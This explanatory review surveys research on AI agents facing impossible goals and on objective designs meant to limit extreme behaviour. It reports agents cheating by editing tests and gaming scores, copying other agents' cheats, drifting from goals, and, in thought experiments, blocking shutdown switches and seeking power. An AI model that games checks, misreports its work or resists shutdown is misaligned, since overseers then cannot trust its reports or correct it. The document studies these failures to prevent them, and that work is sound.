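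Cheating could also carry over to a new problem in the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared, at 39% against 32%.

Zhang's agents, by contrast, never followed another agent's example. They read a short description of what it had done, whereas Vaid's could read working code. Zhang's strict instructions also said that another agent's behaviour didn't count as permission, and the two studies used different models. Any of these could explain the difference. Claude models may not always resist such influence, since Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

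All three violations in Zhang's study followed a forged message giving permission for the edit, supposedly from the person in charge. The agent had no way to verify the sender, and the system's rules still forbade the edit. Fable rejected the message every time.

Sol committed two of the violations, both when it had general-purpose tools that made editing files easy. It considered editing the test in 5 of 7 runs with those tools. When it could change files only by writing out a formal list of edits, it considered editing the test in 1 of 7 runs and never did so. The general-purpose tools also let Sol do other things, such as run its own programs, so Zhang doesn't attribute the difference to convenience alone. Gemini committed the third violation and restored the test on its next turn.

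### Repeated failure and "desperation"

People sometimes cut corners after failing repeatedly, and language models may do something similar. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a possible mechanism in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers asked the model to write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, then fed the stories back to it and recorded the pattern of internal activity for each emotion.

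Next, they gave the model coding tasks with requirements it couldn't honestly meet. In one, it had to write a function that summed a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The pattern for "desperate" was weak during the first attempt, grew stronger after each failure and peaked when the model considered cheating. It faded once the shortcut passed the tests.

To test whether this was only a side effect of failing, the researchers changed the patterns directly. Amplifying the "desperate" pattern made the model cheat more often, and amplifying "calm" made it cheat less. With "desperate" amplified, the model sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed composed and methodical, showing no sign of the pattern. Anthropic stresses that these results don't show whether the model feels anything.

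Other evidence suggests that repeated failure only partly explains the cheating. Zhong and colleagues found that allowing several attempts with feedback raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks only from 33% to 38%. They also found more cheating on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones. We would expect the opposite if struggling with the work were the main cause.

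In Ghosh's records, the typical cheat came on the agent's fourth turn, and 16 of 55 cheats came before the agent had run any tests. The number of consecutive failures predicted cheating no better than chance. Ghosh did this analysis after the main study and hadn't registered it in advance, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparisons.

These findings may be compatible. Ghosh's agents could read the faulty test at the start and see that correct code would fail it. In Anthropic's example, the model wrote a correct solution first and then found that it was too slow. Failures may matter most when a model learns from them that a task is impossible. The two studies also used different models, and a pattern could grow stronger with failure even if failure is not the usual reason for cheating.

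### The same behaviour with achievable goals

Agents also cheat and drift away from their goals when those goals are achievable, so studies of such cases help show how much of this behaviour is due to impossibility.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift in four models from 2024. Each model managed a simulated investment fund with a goal such as maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It could pursue this goal at any time by buying suitable shares. Over 30 simulated quarters, the simulation used news articles and emails from staff and investors to put pressure on the model to pursue the other goal, but never instructed it to change.

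The researchers compared each run with a baseline run that had no such pressure:

drift = share of budget that served the goal in the baseline run − share that served it under pressure

For example, if the shares are 80% and 60%, drift is 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to minimise emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for those told to maximise profit. Telling a model that this was its one and only goal reduced drift significantly in every case. In the hardest setting, the best agent kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process).

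Arike and colleagues also told models to pursue a different goal temporarily, as a step towards the main one. The longer the models pursued the temporary goal, the more they drifted from the main one when they should have switched back. One form of drift was failing to sell the shares they had bought for the temporary goal. An agent can therefore lose track of a goal it could easily have kept pursuing, so if it drifts during an impossible task, the impossibility may not be the reason.

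In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents cheat when they don't need to. Seven agents built models to predict values in tables of data, and tried to score as high as possible on a public test. Each task contained a shortcut that raised this score but didn't improve predictions on new data. In two of the three tasks, an agent could also make real progress honestly. The agents cheated in 57.1% of runs across all three tasks.

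The remaining task was the closest to impossible, because the labels that agents had to predict were random and no honest method could do better than 50% in the long run. Yet agents cheated in only 16.3% of these runs, compared with 72.5% and 82.5% on the tasks that allowed honest progress. Part of this gap may come from the judging. The two AI judges agreed least about this task, and they were told that looking at the test's answers wasn't cheating in itself if the final solution didn't rely on them. The shortcuts also differed between tasks. Even so, agents clearly didn't need an impossible task to cheat, and impossibility may not have made cheating more likely.

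Prasad and colleagues also found that warnings don't always work as well as they did on Sonnet 5.5. A rule against exploiting shortcuts reduced cheating by only 6.2 percentage points on average. It lowered GPT-5.4's rate by 24.4 points, but DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated slightly more often with the rule.

The goals in both studies were open-ended, since a fund can always earn more and an agent can nearly always try for a better score. That might encourage agents to keep going, as it would encourage a maximiser. But neither study compared an open-ended goal with a bounded version of the same task, so they can't show whether capping the goal would have made the agents behave better.

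## How to write an objective that may turn out to be unachievable

A designer who worries that an agent will pursue a goal too hard might cap the goal, so that the agent gains nothing beyond a certain point. *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) shows why a cap isn't enough, using the example of a broomstick told to fill a cauldron. The broomstick can never be certain that the cauldron is full, so it keeps pouring and floods the workshop.

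Bostrom made the same point about a machine whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. It may have miscounted, or its memories may be false, so it keeps checking and builds whatever would help it check better. Bostrom calls this "infrastructure profusion". *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, notes that even a goal of ten clips can lead to this behavior.

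### What another check is worth

Suppose the machine has made its clips and is 99% sure that there are exactly a million. Its utility is 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. Each recount removes nine tenths of the remaining chance of error, so after *k* recounts the probability of success is 1 − 0.01 × 0.1^k. The last column subtracts a penalty of 0.0001 per recount.

| Recounts | Probability of success | Gain from the latest recount | Gain minus cost |
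|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | | |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.0089 |
| 2 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 | 0.0008 |
| 3 | 0.99999 | 0.00009 | −0.00001 |
| 4 | 0.999999 | 0.000009 | −0.000091 |

The recounts can add at most 0.01 in total, but the machine has a reason to make all of them unless there is a penalty, which makes it stop after two.

Peter Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, suggests a small penalty of this kind and thinks the problem is probably easy to avoid. He also suggests rounding the probability of success. If the machine rounds to three decimal places, it gains nothing from recounts after the second. But it loses nothing from them either, so rounding, unlike a penalty, doesn't guarantee that the machine stops.

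The penalty has to reflect the damage the designer wants to prevent. A penalty for each bucket may stop the broomstick before it floods the workshop, but it won't stop one that can divert a river with a single lightly penalized action.

### Whether such agents would seek power

Checking would be more dangerous if it led the machine to seize resources that people need. Bostrom argues that a capable agent with almost any final goal would have reasons to survive, acquire resources and improve itself. Two philosophers doubt that this is true in general.

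Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent whose desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. If it has two options, it is equally likely to prefer either. If it has more, it is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. The value of an option with many possible outcomes is an average over those outcomes, so it is rarely very high or very low. An option with one sure outcome is therefore more likely to be the best, and also more likely to be the worst. In one of Gallow's examples, the agent chooses among three options with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

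Gallow also finds a bias towards options that allow more choices later, but no bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement as such. Becoming more intelligent may even leave more to chance, because the agent can't foresee what it will choose afterwards.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, points out that power can be useful for an agent's goal without the agent seeking it, let alone seeking it until humanity has lost control. Thorstad would find more money useful but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Some theorems about power-seeking show only that agents would avoid shutdown or keep their options open. Thorstad adds that the theorems often assume little about what designers would do, and describe agents that are clever enough to defeat humanity but have little grasp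 of moral reasons. Some of the threats the theorems identify also have simple technical fixes.

The problem with the cap remains despite these doubts. Gallow's results concern an agent whose desires we know nothing about, but we know what the clip counter wants, and more certainty always gives it more of that. Thorstad's point about the bank suggests that the counter behaves so badly because it values nothing that its checking could damage.

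### Satisficers that rewrite themselves

A satisficer can stop checking once it is sure enough, which makes it seem safer, but it may turn itself into a maximiser. Suppose it values each clip equally and accepts any option with an expected total of at least nine. It can stop when it is 90% sure that it has made ten. Stuart Armstrong argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that a satisficer able to modify itself can easily reach its required level by becoming a maximiser. A maximiser always takes the option with the highest expected utility, so it does at least as well as the satisficer would have done. The satisficer may well rewrite itself if that is simpler than working out a plan.

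A commenter on Armstrong's post described a case where a satisficer can reach its level only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. A game-show contestant wants an expected total of at least nine clips. She gets eight if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, the host offers her nine, then ten if she refuses. As a satisficer, she would accept the nine, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5. As a maximiser, she would wait for the ten, which raises her expected total to nine. An agent that chose a whole plan at the start could plan to refuse the nine, but it would then already be acting like a maximiser.

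Other commenters replied that the argument depends on how Armstrong defines a satisficer. We could instead cap the utility of clips at nine, so that a tenth clip is worth nothing. The contestant then expects 8.5 whether or not she rewrites herself, so she has no reason to do it. Armstrong's satisficer would also be satisfied with a one in 10^100 chance of making 10^101 clips, because the expected total is ten, but that chance is worth almost nothing to the capped agent. Armstrong answered that the capped agent is a maximiser with bounded utility. It therefore has the clip counter's problem. The two sides disagree mainly about what to call a satisficer.

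Armstrong later argued that the more basic problem is that a satisficer's behaviour is undefined. Suppose pressing a button makes one clip, and one clip is enough. The satisficer may press the button and stop, or it may first send out a machine to turn the universe into cream cheese, since both plans make a clip. A "good enough" threshold excludes only plans that achieve too little, so a designer who wants the agent to do as little as necessary has to add that as a separate requirement.

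### Sampling from the better options

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule that does specify how to choose among good options. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, the agent starts with a distribution of actions that the designer trusts, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one at random with probability proportional to its weight. Taylor calls this agent a quantilizer.

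Let γ(a) be the probability of action *a* in the trusted distribution, and let h(a) be the harm it does, which is never negative. Keeping only the best fraction *q* means scaling up the probabilities that remain, so no action's probability rises above γ(a)/q. Therefore

expected harm ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q) × h(a) = (1/q) × expected harm under γ

A quantilizer that samples from the top tenth of actions can do at most ten times as much expected harm as sampling from the trusted distribution would. This limit holds even if the designer doesn't know which actions are harmful.

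Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely actions, with utilities spread evenly from 0.001 to 1. The action with the highest utility also does 500 units of harm, which the designer forgot to include in the utility function.

| Rule | Average utility | Chance of the harmful action | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the trusted distribution | 0.50 | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| Quantilize with q = 0.1 | 0.95 | 1% | 5 |
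| Quantilize with q = 0.01 | 0.996 | 10% | 50 |
| Maximise | 1 | 100% | 500 |

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. No other rule gets more utility for the same limit on harm, because the limit caps the probability of each action and the quantilizer gives the best actions as much probability as the cap allows.

*When to use quantilization* explains that the guarantee depends on the assumption that anything the designer left out can only make an action worse. If an action could also have an enormously good effect that the designer left out, a quantilizer might do harm by choosing it less often than a person would. When omitted effects can be good or bad without limit, only copying the trusted distribution gives any guarantee.

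### A quantilizer with a hopeless goal

When every action is certain to fail, they all tie, so the definition must specify how to rank them. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a version that divides the probability among tied actions in proportion to their weights in the trusted distribution. If all the actions tie, the agent copies that distribution. It then does what the trusted person would have done, so its expected harm doesn't increase.

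A small doubt about whether the goal is impossible also has a limited effect. Suppose the paperclip maker has goal (b), which counts only reaching 2,000 clips, in the world with matter for 1,000. The trusted distribution gives its three plans a probability of 1/3 each, and *q* is 1/2. The one-in-a-million chance that someone measured the matter wrongly puts the fast run at the top of the ranking, which raises its probability from 1/3 to 2/3. The slow run and standing idle get 1/6 each. A maximiser with the same doubt would always choose the fast run.

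The bound is less reassuring if the trusted people sometimes cheat. Suppose a programming task has a faulty test that correct code can't pass, and 5% of programmers would cheat on it. Only their solutions pass, so those solutions rank at the top. With *q* at 0.1, a quantilizer rewarded for passing would cheat half the time. The designer should therefore check how the trusted people behave on impossible tasks as well as on ordinary ones.

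Repeated choices weaken the guarantee. A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth at every step can multiply the probability of a harmful sequence by ten each time, or by a million after six steps. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, under an assumption about how harm arises, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

Quantilizers may also avoid Armstrong's problem. According to MIRI, handing decisions to a maximiser is a good way to satisfice but not necessarily a good way to quantilize. A quantilizer will rarely delegate to a maximiser if doing so is very unlikely under the trusted distribution.

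It is less clear how to build a useful quantilizer. *Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions would come from, and a reply in a comment thread published by Forethought calls training a quantilizer an open problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, does not expect limits on the amount of optimisation to be worthwhile, because they also restrict an agent's planning in harmless tasks. It also discusses training agents to plan only a short way ahead, with people approving each step. It cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in which this prevented some multi-step reward hacking.

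### Aiming for a range

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that measures several quantities and tries to bring the expected total of each into a range set by the user, rather than maximising. In one example, a shopper wants ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The agent has no reason to buy an eleventh piece or to find the lowest possible price.

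For a single quantity, the method first calculates the lowest and highest expected totals that any plan could achieve. For the paperclip maker with matter for 1,000 clips, these are 0 if it stands idle and 800 if it makes the fast run. If the user asks for an expected 600, the machine can choose the slow run, which yields 790 clips, with a probability of about 76%, and otherwise stand idle. In a longer task, the agent sets a new target range for the rest of the task after each step. This range must still be achievable and must keep the overall expectation on target.

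Many combinations of actions usually meet the target, so the agent can use other criteria to choose among them. Dima and colleagues suggest keeping the results predictable, staying close to a default way of acting, and avoiding situations where a malfunction could cause great disorder. They advise against fully optimising any of these criteria, because that could bring back the extreme behaviour the method is meant to avoid.

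A criterion like this is needed because outcomes can be terrible even when their average is sensible. For example, an agent told to return the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level could meet the target in expectation by randomising between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

The algorithm guarantees success only if some plan can bring the expected totals into the requested range. It must first find an achievable point in that range, and it can't start if there is none. If the user asks for 2,000 clips, the machine can discover before acting that the most it can expect is 800. The same check works for an all-or-nothing goal if the user asks for a minimum probability of success. A request for at least a 50% chance of 2,000 clips fails the check because the best plan has a one-in-two-million chance, so the agent doesn't gamble on that chance.

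But the designer still has to decide what the agent should do when the target is unachievable. Moving the target to the nearest achievable value would make the agent act exactly like a maximiser, because the nearest achievable value to 2,000 is 800, and the only way to expect 800 clips is to make the fast run. A target well inside the achievable range leaves the agent more freedom, as does reporting the problem and waiting for a new request. The method also assumes that the agent's model of the world is correct, so the check can give the wrong answer if it isn't.

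### When requirements conflict

If a goal consists of several requirements that can't all be met, the designer needs to say which of them may give way. Engineers often do this with slack terms, which measure how far each requirement falls short and charge the agent for the shortfall. Suppose a traveller wants to pay at most £500 and arrive by noon, and there are three flights:

| Flight | Price | Arrival | Over budget | Late |
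|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £620 | 11:00 | £120 | 0 hours |
| B | £450 | 15:00 | £0 | 3 hours |
| C | £540 | 13:00 | £40 | 1 hour |

With strict requirements, no flight is acceptable. With slack terms, the agent picks the flight with the lowest value of

pounds over budget + *w* × hours late

The choice depends on *w*, the number of pounds that each hour of delay counts as. If *w* is 10, the totals for A, B and C are 120, 30 and 50, so the agent books B. If *w* is 50, they are 120, 150 and 90, and it books C. If *w* is 100, they are 120, 300 and 140, and it books A.

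A priority order requires no weights. The agent gets as close as it can to meeting the most important requirement, and considers the next one only to choose among the remaining options. It books B if the budget comes first and A if punctuality does. It never books C, which comes fairly close to meeting both. An agent that puts the budget first would also prefer a £500 flight arriving at midnight to C. Selten's scheme, which lowers one aspiration level at a time, is more flexible, but its result depends on the order in which it lowers them.

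Some requirements should have no slack. A coding agent may reasonably fail a faulty test, but it shouldn't be able to break the rule against editing tests in exchange for a higher score. If passing the tests and leaving them unedited both have slack terms, a high enough score would justify editing them.

Eckersley argues that in some moral decisions there are no acceptable weights for the competing goals. The impossibility theorems in ethics show that several plausible principles can together require A to be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. A fixed exchange rate between total and average wellbeing might seem right for today's population, but if technology allowed a far larger population, the total could outweigh the average completely. Learning people's values from their judgments wouldn't help, because those judgments contain the same conflict. Eckersley therefore thinks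 systems making high-stakes decisions, such as how to allocate doctors' time, should have uncertain objectives.

One version allows the agent to treat two outcomes as incomparable. In a cycle like the one above, at least two of the comparisons must then be uncertain. If the agent were sure that A is better than B and B is better than C, it would have to conclude that A is better than C, so that comparison couldn't be the only uncertain one.

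Another version assigns a probability to each comparison. Any consistent ranking violates at least one of the three principles, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 1, and at least one must be 1/3 or more. With a cycle of *n* principles, an agent can spread the violations across them, but it can't get every probability below 1/n.

An uncertain agent still needs a way to act. Eckersley's options include doing nothing, choosing at random, searching for a clearly better action and asking a person. None of these is ideal. Eckersley also proposes that the agent act only when one option is more likely to be best than any other by a set margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. This is sensible when someone is available to answer, but in an emergency, waiting may be the worst choice.

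### No preference about how long to run

The designs described so far mostly don't cover whether the agent should let someone switch it off. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between trajectories of different lengths, where a trajectory is everything that happens from the start of an agent's run until its shutdown. The agent still prefers some trajectories to others of the same length, so it can do useful work.

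Having no preference between two trajectories is different from finding them exactly equally good. If an agent found them equally good, any small improvement to one would make the agent prefer it. But Thornley's agent keeps choosing at random between a short and a long trajectory however much either improves.

Thornley shows that, under some further conditions, such an agent ignores how its choices affect the probability of shutdown at each point. Suppose a machine that values clips has a 50% chance of being switched off early. It can use one clip's worth of metal to block the switch, which cuts the chance to 1%.

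| | Clips if switched off early | Clips if not | Expected clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 3 | 10 | 6.5 |
| Block the switch | 2 | 9 | 8.93 |

An ordinary maximiser blocks the switch, but Thornley's agent leaves it alone, because it compares the options separately for each length and would get one fewer clip by blocking in both cases.

Thornley's training method gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length, and prevents it from remembering which lengths it chose before. Thornley and colleagues found that the method works in simple reinforcement-learning agents.

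This would help if an agent were stuck on an impossible task, because its owner could switch it off without resistance. But it gives the agent no reason to stop by itself. An agent that still assigns some probability to success may keep working until someone intervenes.

### Giving the agent a way to finish

A designer can also make an honest report of failure part of the goal. Suppose success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and a correct report that the task is impossible is worth *r*. An agent that must choose between trying and reporting should try only if its chance of success is above *r*. If *r* is 0.1, the paperclip maker reports the shortage in the world with matter for 1,000 clips. In the world with matter for 2,000, it makes the fast run, which has an even chance of success. If *r* were 0.6, it would have a reason to report failure even in the second world, where success is possible,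 so the designer also needs a way to check reports.

An objective must give cheating a lower expected score than reporting that the goal cannot be achieved. Suppose a success scores 1, a report scores 0.1, and a reviewer catches half of all cheats. If an undetected cheat scores as a success and a detected one loses *L* points, cheating scores 0.5 − 0.5*L* on average, so *L* must be above 0.8 for reporting to score higher. With no penalty, cheating scores 0.5 on average, five times as much as reporting.

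Language models may not follow this arithmetic, though GPT-5 did cheat much less when it could hand an impossible task to a person.

### The designs on one impossible goal

The table compares the designs on the paperclip maker's problem when there is only enough matter for 1,000 clips and the agent has the same one-in-a-million doubt about the shortage. Except where noted, only reaching 2,000 clips counts.

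| Design | What the machine does | What the designer must specify |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser with a capped goal | Makes the fast run for a one-in-two-million chance | Only the goal |
| The same, with a cost of one millionth for running | Stands idle | What counts as a cost, and how much |
| Satisficer that accepts a 50% chance of success | Finds no acceptable plan, so its behaviour is undefined | A level, a fallback and a way to choose among acceptable plans |
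| Quantilizer with q = 1/2 | Makes the fast run with probability 2/3, and otherwise makes the slow run or stands idle | A trusted distribution and *q* |
| Aspiration-based agent that wants a 50% chance of success | Finds before acting that the request is infeasible | A range, a model of the world and a fallback |
| Maximiser with a slack term for missing clips | Makes the fast run, for an expected 800 clips | A measure of the shortfall, and its weight against other aims |
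| Thornley's agent | Makes the fast run, but won't pay to avoid shutdown | Preferences between trajectories of each length |
| Maximiser with a report worth 0.1 | Reports the shortage | The value of a report, and a way to check it |

An uncertain objective would change nothing here, because the machine has only one requirement and nothing for it to conflict with.

Some of the designs work better together. The aspiration-based agent can detect that a request is infeasible but has no built-in response, and sending a report would give it one. A running cost keeps the machine from pursuing a tiny chance of success, but by itself it leaves the owner with an idle machine and no explanation. Thornley's condition could be added to several of the other designs, so that the owner could still switch the machine off if the designer had set the cost or the value of a report badly.
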